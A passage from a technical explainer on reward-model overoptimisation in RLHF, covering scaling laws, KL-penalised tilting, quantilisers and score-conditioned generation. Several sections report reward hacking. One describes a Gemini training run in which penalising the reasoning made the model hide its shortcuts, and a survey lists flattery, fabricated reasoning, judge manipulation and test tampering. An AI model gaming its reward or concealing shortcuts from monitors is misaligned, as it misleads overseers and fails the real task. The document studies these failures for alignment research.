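with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly speaking, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it bends downwards. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and the whole gain has vanished at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning is more forgiving, because its gain vanishes only at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

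Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it still fitted up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

They suggest that chance error explains why the gold reward initially rises more slowly than the surrogate reward, and that extrapolation error explains most of the later decline. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately. In their example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a surrogate may learn that longer is always better. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

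**Surrogate size.** Larger surrogates gave higher peaks and a weaker decline. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given size.

Training the surrogate on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, surrogates of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped a great deal, but making four passes over the same data did not help.

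**Language model size.** A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. The two had almost the same gap between surrogate and gold reward, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it's unclear how far this extends.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. When compared at equal surrogate reward, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

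The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found consistent overoptimisation at all three sizes. The reward implicit in DPO is still a surrogate learned from the same limited comparisons.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

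Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues, at MIT, propose an answer based on a simple model in which true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

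where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ holds even for a perfect surrogate, because a model that stays close to the reference model can favour good answers only so much. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining answers, so the most an optimiser can do is find the best of those $2M$. The expected value of that best answer follows the same square-root formula as the overestimate from selection.

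Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the limit surprisingly little. If every answer is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. The bound also suggests letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Smaller values waste some of the data, and larger ones risk overoptimisation. However, the bound only levels off, so it doesn't explain why the true reward should fall.

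To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained surrogates of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each surrogate, they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest surrogates, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

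The same pattern held with realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. Such noise falls mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does the least damage. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from an unchanged language model, so the results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it agrees with the labels on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, but an optimiser moves towards outputs that are rare in that source.

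Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly except for one in a thousand, which is bad but gets the top score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But best-of-10 would select a bad answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Whether a reward model is good enough therefore depends on how hard somebody optimises against it.

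Some large errors are harmless. Adding a large constant to every predicted reward, for example, greatly increases a surrogate's mean squared error but does not change the result of optimisation.

Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with the same loss on held-out data to be equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data, but they found only weak evidence for this. Among the language models that Tang and colleagues trained, those that were better at judging responses were not better at writing them. Held-out accuracy can still reveal a useless surrogate, such as one trained on too few comparisons, but it can't show that an accurate surrogate will withstand strong optimisation.

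### Label error

The gold reward model experiments leave out label error by design, and Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters judged by appearance and approved of behaviour they did not want, so even a perfect model of their ratings would have given that behaviour a high reward.

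In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run that was separate from the released models. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. As a result, the model was penalised for admitting to shortcuts as well as for taking them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon.

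*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. But features that go with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. The evidence comes from one small run, but it is consistent with how the penalty worked, since the model was penalised less for shortcuts it didn't mention.

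Label error can ruin a model quickly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a deliberate loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the surrogate reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training data and to zero after two.

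More labels of the same kind cannot correct label error, and a better surrogate reproduces the error more faithfully. The direct remedy is to change what the scores measure. Conservatism offers limited help, because it lowers rewards where the data are thin, and here plenty of data support the wrong reward. It can still keep the model close to its starting point, which limits both the damage and the benefit. Deng and colleagues applied a small KL penalty, but the true reward still collapsed.

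That may never be fully possible. In their April survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that any reward reduces a complicated human goal to a much simpler signal, so very different behaviours receive the same score, as when a checker sees only the final answer. They describe exploits that become more serious as models grow more capable, from padding and flattery, to fabricating reasoning and manipulating the judge, to tampering with the tests. They consider reward hacking inevitable when a model is strongly optimised against such a signal.

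*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, disagrees that failure is inevitable. It treats a gap between surrogate and true reward as something to measure in each case, because the true reward may rise, stall or fall as the surrogate reward improves. The experiments support this more cautious view. In *Better Call Reward*, an October 2026 study of legal reasoning, the surrogate reward favoured surface features such as citations and legal jargon. It climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed around zero. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell, and Deng and colleagues found that it collapsed completely. The surrogate reward climbed in all of these experiments, so developers need an independent measure of the true reward to know which outcome they are getting.

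## Conditioning on a score compared with maximising it

In all of these experiments, training maximised the surrogate reward. A developer could instead use conditional generation to produce outputs that score well and that the reference model could plausibly have written. The KL penalty already makes RLHF a form of conditional generation, so the choice of method is mostly about how strongly to favour the very highest scores.

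### Bayes' rule for scores

Here $x$ is an output and $y$ is its score, as in work on optimisation. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the reference model writes $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ then receives the score $y$. (The same output can receive different scores, for example from raters who disagree.) The probability of getting both this output and this score is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Starting from the score instead, the same probability is $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $p(y)$ gives Bayes' rule:

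$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". We can drop $p(y)$ because it is the same for every output.

The product $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ is large only for outputs that are both plausible and likely to get the score. Gradient ascent on a cat classifier produces static because the classifier gives only $p(y \mid x)$. A model of real photographs would assign static a $p(x)$ so close to zero that the product would favour ordinary pictures of cats. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on building AI agents from generative models, draws the same contrast. Image generators given the caption "cat" produce normal-looking cats because they sample from the distribution of pictures with that caption.

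Kim and colleagues use this rule to divide offline methods into two groups. An inverse method learns the left-hand side directly by training a generator on pairs of score and output, so that a developer can specify the score an output should have. A forward method learns the two factors on the right separately. Its generator is trained without scores, and a surrogate reward steers it. RLHF is a forward method, with the pretrained language model as $p(x)$ and the reward model in place of $p(y \mid x)$.

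If every model were perfect, the two approaches would produce the same distribution, but in practice they make different mistakes. A forward method can learn $p(x)$ from unscored text, which is plentiful, but its optimiser can exploit errors in the surrogate. An inverse method has no separate surrogate to exploit, but it can learn how outputs relate to scores only from scored examples, so its outputs are unreliable when the requested score is rare in those examples.

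### Four requests and five kinds of answer

A "high score" can mean at least four things: the single highest-scoring output, an output with a specific score, any output above a threshold, or a general preference for higher scores. An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model gives five kinds of answer to a question. The surrogate reward is correct for four of them and badly wrong for the fifth, which the model gives very rarely.

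| Kind of answer | Reference probability | Surrogate reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor) | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| B (fair) | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| C (good) | 0.18 | 3 | 3 |
| D (excellent) | 0.0199 | 4 | 4 |
| E (worthless but overrated) | 0.0001 | 8 | 0 |

Before steering, the surrogate and true rewards both average 1.92, and an evaluation on a few hundred ordinary samples would probably include no E.

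The highest-scoring output is an E, with a true reward of 0, and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty trains the model to produce it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal model under this objective puts all the probability on one output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking. If the surrogate rated E correctly, the model would move to D answers, but it could still settle on one of them and repeat it word for word. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward. A collapsed model also loses the range of alternatives that developers can use to estimate its uncertainty.

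Asking for an exact score of 4 gives only D answers, and asking for 8 gives only E. Nothing scores 5, so $p(y)$ is zero for that request and Bayes' rule gives no result. Scores in real data are usually noisy. If each recorded score is the surrogate reward plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a request for a 4 returns C answers 55% of the time, B answers 34% and D answers only 10%, because C is nine times as common as D and noise can raise a C answer's score to 4. The average true reward is 2.73. E almost disappears because its surrogate reward is far above 4, so requesting an exact score can exclude outputs with suspiciously high surrogate rewards.

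Threshold conditioning draws outputs from the reference model and keeps only those whose scores meet a chosen threshold. Requiring a score of at least 4 leaves D and E in their original proportions of 199 to 1, so the average true reward is 3.98. Requiring a score of more than 4 leaves only E, and the average drops to 0.

Exponential tilting excludes nothing. It is the reweighting from the earlier example with three outputs, with a temperature $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$:

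$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, C's weight is $0.18 \times e^3 \approx 3.62$, E's is $0.0001 \times e^8 \approx 0.30$, and the five weights add up to $Z \approx 9.51$, so C has probability 38% and E has probability 3.1%. Halving $\beta$ squares the exponential factors, and E's probability rises to 85%.

| Request | Probability of E | Average surrogate reward | Average true reward | KL divergence from the reference model |
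|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Exactly 4, without noise | 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| At least 4 | 0.5% | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.91 |
| More than 4 | 100% | 8.00 | 0.00 | 9.21 |
| Tilting, $\beta = 1$ | 3.1% | 2.71 | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| Tilting, $\beta = 0.5$ | 85% | 7.26 | 0.49 | 7.56 |

All the requests in the table are closely related. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes a way to sample from a tilted distribution in two steps. The first step draws a score $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{y/\beta}$ times that score's frequency among the reference model's outputs, and the second samples one of the outputs with that score. Threshold conditioning uses the same two steps with a different rule for drawing the score. Outputs with equal surrogate rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so if one D answer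 was twice as likely as another before steering, it still is afterwards.

### Why a KL penalty leads to tilting

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The best possible $\pi$ is exactly the tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$, and the proof is short. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi_\beta$ and solving for the reward gives

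$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Now substitute this into $J$ and write out the KL divergence as an average over $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(x)}{p(x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)} \right] + \beta \log Z = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, provided $Z$ is finite.

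In the five-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model scores $J = 1.92$, and the tilted distribution scores $2.71 - 0.46 = 2.25$, which is $\log 9.51$, as the formula predicts. Conditioning on a reward of at least 4 scores only $4.02 - 3.91 = 0.11$, so it would be a poor solution to the RLHF problem, although its true reward is much higher.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same optimum with calculus, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each output while keeping the total probability at one. At the optimum, $r(x) - \beta \log(\pi(x)/p(x))$ has the same value for every output. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise $J$. At $\beta = 1$, E has a reward of 8 and its probability is multiplied by 313, so the value is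 $8 - \log 313 \approx 2.25$. A has a reward of 1 and becomes less probable, with a log ratio of about $-1.25$, so its value is also about 2.25.

Because the tilted distribution maximises $J$, no other distribution with the same KL divergence can have a higher average surrogate reward. This average includes any reward that comes from the surrogate's mistakes.

### A reward as evidence

The tilted distribution also answers a question about conditioning. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no event that is more likely for outputs with higher rewards. Call the event "good", and suppose that no reward is higher than some number $c$. Let

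$$P(\text{good} \mid x) = e^{(r(x) - c)/\beta}.$$

Subtracting $c$ keeps this probability at or below 1. (Korbak and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that rewards are never positive.) Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{(r(x)-c)/\beta}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,e^{(r(x')-c)/\beta}} = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} = \pi_\beta(x),$$

because the factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The reference model plays the part of a prior, meaning what we expect before seeing any evidence, and the reward supplies the evidence.

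We could carry this out by sampling from the reference model and accepting each answer with probability $P(\text{good} \mid x)$. With $c = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this always accepts an E, but accepts a D 1.8% of the time and a B 0.25% of the time. It keeps about one sample in 313, and 3.1% of the kept samples are E answers, the same share as in the tilted distribution. Threshold conditioning works the same way, with an acceptance probability of either 0 or 1. So does a rule such as "never swear", an example from Korbak and colleagues, which removes every output with a swear word and leaves the others in their original proportions.

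For some scores, the event has a natural meaning. If $r(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds $x$ inoffensive, then tilting at $\beta = 1$ means conditioning on one reader finding it inoffensive. Tilting at $\beta = 0.5$ squares that probability, which is the same as requiring two independent readers to find $x$ inoffensive, and $\beta = 0.1$ requires ten. But the probability comes from a single surrogate, so tilting at a small $\beta$ counts the same estimate, with the same error, many times as if it came from independent readers.

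Reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula have a similar interpretation, because $e^{r(x_1) - r(x_2)}$ is the model's estimate of the odds that a person prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$. At $\beta = 1$, tilting multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by those odds. The surrogate in the example estimates the odds that a person prefers E to D at 55 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, tilting multiplies the ratio of E's probability to D's by almost 3,000.

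### What the equivalence means for training

A KL-penalised maximiser is therefore also a conditional generator, at least when training finds the optimum. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment has two separate steps, choosing a target distribution and then approximating it. Either step can go wrong. The tilted distribution in the example at $\beta = 0.5$ is a bad target, and perfect training would reproduce it exactly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which trains a model to resemble a chosen target. Distribution matching also allows targets and measures of closeness that RLHF can't express.

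Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward contributes little. They say that maximising reward without the KL penalty makes models degenerate, whereas distribution matching works well without reinforcement learning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward always pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only pushes the other way and needs careful tuning. The paper's alternative is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This preserves variety but does not protect against a faulty surrogate. If the five kinds of answer were the outcomes, E would have a probability of 8/18, or 44%, unless a separate penalty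 kept the model near the reference.

Training also normally ends before reaching the optimum. Developers often stop a run once the KL divergence reaches a chosen level, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal equivalence holds for such runs. It adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty increased surrogate reward at a given KL divergence but not true reward.

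One regularity in RLHF training does fit the tilted optimum. Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained that average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in an earlier experiment. Suppose that rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Tilting then raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a rise of

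$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

which is the observed pattern. This makes the pattern less mysterious, although it does not prove that a model passes through tilted distributions during training.

A model may also be unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this with bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before. Valid outputs receive a reward and invalid ones receive nothing, so tilting with a small $\beta$ should come close to conditioning on validity. At $\beta = 0.02$, models trained from eight random base models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but concentrated on very few of them. Total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The trained models' average distance from the conditional target was 0.70,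 though another bigram model could have reached 0.36.

The proof above explains why this happens. Training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$, which averages over what the trained model writes. At a small $\beta$, this penalises invalid outputs heavily and the omission of some valid outputs comparatively lightly. The divergence in the opposite direction penalises omissions more than invalid outputs. The bigram model that was best by that measure covered the target much better, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. A developer who needs valid outputs might reasonably prefer the collapsed model, even though its outputs poorly represent the range of valid outputs the reference model would write.

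### Shape and strength

The KL divergences in the table differ widely, so the methods differ partly in strength. We can compare the shapes of their output distributions by holding the KL divergence fixed. If we keep the outputs in an event with probability $\alpha$ and discard the rest, every remaining output becomes $1/\alpha$ times as likely, so the divergence is exactly $\log(1/\alpha)$. Requiring a reward of at least 4 keeps 2% of the outputs, which gives $\log 50 \approx 3.91$.

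Tilting reaches the same divergence at $\beta \approx 0.62$. Its average surrogate reward there is 5.21, higher than the threshold's 4.02, but its average true reward is only 1.62, compared with 3.98, because 45% of its answers are E. Under gentler optimisation, at a divergence of 0.46, tilting does slightly better, with a true reward of 2.46 compared with 2.35 for keeping the top 63% of outputs. No value of $\beta$ raises tilting's true reward above about 2.47.

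Thresholds work so well here because E is rare. If 1% of the reference model's answers were E, and A were correspondingly less common, requiring a score of at least 4 would give a true reward of only 2.66. Thresholding limits the influence of rare mistakes but does not protect against common ones that score above the threshold.

The size of an error also affects tilting and thresholds differently. If the surrogate gave E a reward of 5 instead of 8, conditioning on at least 4 would produce the same distribution, but the true reward from tilting at $\beta = 0.5$ would rise from 0.49 to 3.13. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes tilting as the most optimiser-like kind of conditioning because a sufficiently high reward can outweigh any degree of rarity.

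A fixed threshold has a weakness because rewards fitted to comparisons have no common zero across prompts. Adding 10 to every reward on one prompt leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels in $Z$, but could put every answer to that prompt above the threshold. Developers can avoid this by setting each prompt's threshold at the reward that a chosen fraction of the reference model's outputs for that prompt exceed.

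### Quantilisers and a limit on every output

Conditioning on a top fraction of outputs instead of a score gives a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a 2016 paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantiliser as selecting at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. For a language model, the base distribution is the reference model, and the surrogate reward ranks its outputs.

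Taylor's bound holds for conditioning on any event $A$. If the event has probability $\alpha$ under the reference model, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid A) = \frac{p(x)\,P(A \mid x)}{\alpha} \le \frac{p(x)}{\alpha},$$

because $P(A \mid x)$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. No output becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before, whatever reward the surrogate gives it. Adding up over outputs extends the bound to any group of them, so a quantiliser that keeps the top 10% produces harmful outputs at most ten times as often as the reference model. The safety argument built on this bound also needs the reference model's expected harm to be small.

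Sometimes the cut-off falls within a group of tied answers, and the quantiliser keeps only part of the group. The proof covers this case, with $P(A \mid x)$ between 0 and 1 for those answers. In the example, keeping the top 1% means keeping E and about half of D, which gives an average true reward of 3.96. Keeping the top 0.1% gives 3.6, and the true reward reaches 0 only at the top 0.01%. It falls much more gradually than it did when a score threshold moved past 4.

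*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the bound and Taylor's proof that quantilisers offer the best worst-case guarantee under certain assumptions. Quantilisers are also optimal in a simpler sense. If no output may become more than $1/q$ times as likely, a developer gets the highest average surrogate reward by raising the probability of the top-scoring output to its limit, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The result is a quantiliser that keeps the top fraction $q$. Tilting solves the same problem when the limit applies to the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. That average can stay low even when a few outputs become far more likely.

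The bound becomes less practical to use as $q$ shrinks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilisers by sampling, notes that the amount of optimisation grows only with $\log(1/q)$, while the number of samples needed grows with $1/q$. Going from the top 2% to the top 0.02% raises the KL divergence from 3.91 to 8.52, but the average number of samples per accepted output rises from 50 to 5,000.

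Tilting multiplies the probability of $x$ by $e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. If rewards have no upper limit and $Z$ is finite, this factor has no upper bound, because for any number $M$ some output has a reward above $\beta \log(MZ)$, and tilting makes that output more than $M$ times as likely. In the example, tilting makes E 313 times as likely at $\beta = 1$ and about 8,460 times as likely at $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 50 times under a threshold of 4. The lack of a bound doesn't contradict the proof for events, because the "good" event exists only when rewards have a maximum $c$. Even then, the bound depends on the event's probability, which depends on the surrogate's scores and on $\beta$, so the developer has not chosen the bound in advance.

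Matters are worse if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. $Z$ is then infinite at every $\beta$, and the KL-penalised objective has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average surrogate reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose one output in a million mistakenly receives a surrogate reward of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average surrogate reward at a KL divergence of only 0.006, while 99.9% of outputs are no better than before.

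Conditioning on a threshold has the same problem if developers keep raising the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, conditioning on an ever higher surrogate reward brings the average true reward back to its starting value, because the few outputs above the threshold are there due to their errors. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, conditioning and maximising can both raise the true reward indefinitely.

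Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails by using Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards were approximately normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. This gives little evidence about whether the errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't.

They note that a bounded reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure. Capping the surrogate reward at a level $c$ also means that tilting can make an output at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely, at any temperature, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score at least $c$. Each of those outputs contributes $e^{c/\beta}$ to the sum, so $Z \ge \alpha e^{c/\beta}$, and no output's factor exceeds $e^{c/\beta}$. With a cap of 4 in the example, tilting at $\beta = 0.5$ gives an average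 true reward of 3.17, up from 0.49. As $\beta$ approaches zero, capped tilting becomes threshold conditioning at 4, and the average rises to 3.98.

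## Training a model to generate text given its score

Conditioning by sampling is wasteful. If one output in 50 meets the threshold, a developer has to generate and discard 49 others on average to get it. An inverse method avoids this by training a generator to write such outputs directly:

1. Score every example in the offline dataset, and put the score, or a word such as "good" or "bad", in front of the example as a label.
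2. Train the generator to predict the example after its label.
3. To use the generator, supply a high label and let it write what follows.

Training minimises the usual language-modelling loss, the average of $-\log \pi(x \mid y)$, where $x$ is an output and $y$ is its label. This average is lowest when $\pi(x \mid y)$ equals the data's $p(x \mid y)$, the left-hand side of Bayes' rule. If people have not scored the examples, a surrogate reward can be used to score them. The surrogate scores only existing examples, so no optimiser searches for its mistakes.

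In the example with five kinds of answer, suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers and labels those with a surrogate reward of at least 4 as "good". About 20 answers get this label. Nearly all of them are D answers, and there is only a 10% chance that they include an E. After training, the generator should therefore write D answers when given the label "good". But it has only about 20 examples of "good" answers, and if one of them is an E, it also learns to write E answers.

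### From scores to designs and actions

Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, explain the advantage of an inverse model, which generates a design from a score. When an optimiser searches for designs that a surrogate scores highly, it has a huge space in which to find the surrogate's errors. The score given to an inverse model is a single number, which is easy to keep within a sensible range, and the model learns to produce designs like those in the data. Many designs can share a score, so the network also takes a random vector $z$, and different values of $z$ give different designs. In problems with a context, such as a prompt, the network takes that as input too.

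Developers want the model to be most accurate at high scores, where examples are scarce. Training only on the best few would leave too little data, so Kumar and Levine give more weight to high scores but less to scores with very few examples. Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, sort the examples into bins by score and use the weight

$$w = \frac{n}{n + K}\, e^{-(y_{\max} - y)/\tau},$$

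where $n$ is the number of examples in the bin, $y$ is the bin's score and $y_{\max}$ is the best score in the data. With $K = 100$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a bin of 25 examples at the best score gets a weight of 0.2. A bin of 900 examples gets 0.33 if its score is 0.1 below the best, and only 0.006 if it is 0.5 below.

Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks still use a surrogate to choose the requested score and $z$, and they require its prediction to agree roughly with the requested score. The search covers only one number and a fairly short vector, so it has much less room to find the surrogate's errors than a search over whole designs.

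*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to sequences of actions, using the kind of network that underlies language models. For each step of a recorded game, the data contain, in order, the return-to-go (the total reward from that step to the end), the game's state, and the action taken. The network learns to predict the action from everything before it. To use the network, a developer sets a high return-to-go at the start, and the software subtracts each reward as it arrives.

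One illustration is finding the shortest path between two points in a network. Each step has a reward of −1, so a return-to-go of −3 means the goal is three steps away. The training data contained only random walks, but the model generated shortest paths when conditioned on the highest possible return at each point.

On simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning, a leading offline reinforcement learning method, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of the same data averaged 46.4. On Atari, the decision transformer roughly matched or beat conservative Q-learning in three of the four games, but in Qbert it scored 15.4 while conservative Q-learning scored 104.2.

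### Strengthening the label

A trained generator may respond only weakly to its label. Classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation, strengthens the response. It was designed for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove the noise in many small steps. Let $s(x)$ be the direction in which $\log p(x)$ rises fastest, and $s(x, y)$ the same for $\log p(x \mid y)$. At each step, the model follows

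$$(1 + \omega)\, s(x, y) - \omega\, s(x).$$

At $\omega = -1$ the label has no effect, and $\omega = 0$ gives ordinary conditioning. A positive $\omega$ exaggerates the difference that the label makes, usually at the cost of variety. By Bayes' rule, $s(x, y)$ is $s(x)$ plus the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$, so the formula aims, at least approximately, at a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^{1 + \omega}.$$

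At $\omega = 2$, guidance therefore counts one label as if three independent raters had given it. Tilting at a low temperature causes the same kind of overcounting.

One network can learn to denoise both with and without the label if training sometimes hides it. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues hid the label 15% of the time. They then requested the best score in the dataset, with $\omega = 2$, on six Design-Bench tasks. For each task, they generated 256 candidates and reported the best score, which indicates little about a typical candidate. The average across tasks was 0.787, compared with 0.770 for model inversion networks and 0.672 for gradient ascent on a surrogate. An evolutionary search averaged 0.816, but its results varied much more between runs. On the superconductor task, the diffusion model did very poorly without guidance.

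Kim and colleagues note that a separate classifier can also supply the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$, but that researchers use this version less, partly because sampling might exploit the classifier's errors.

For a language model, the counterpart applies to each next token $w$, given the text so far, $h$:

$$\log \tilde p(w \mid h, y) = (1 + \omega) \log p(w \mid h, y) - \omega \log p(w \mid h) + \text{constant},$$

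where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 without the label, and that the label "good" raises the first to 0.8. At $\omega = 1$, their weights are $0.8^2/0.5 = 1.28$ and $0.2^2/0.5 = 0.08$, so the first token's probability becomes 94%.

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula with a prompt in place of the label. The method needs no special training because the same model can run with and without the prompt, though this nearly doubles the computation. With $\omega = 0.5$, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model correctly predicted the last word of a passage 81.3% of the time, up from 73.6%. On mathematics problems, mild guidance improved accuracy and strong guidance reduced it.

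Strong guidance can also promote very unlikely tokens. If the example had a third token, with a probability of 0.001 with the label and 0.00001 without it, that token's weight at $\omega = 2$ would be 10. The first token's weight is about 2, so the model would pick the rare token 83% of the time. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) prevents this by excluding tokens that are very unlikely under the prompt, even if the prompt makes them much more likely than they would otherwise be.

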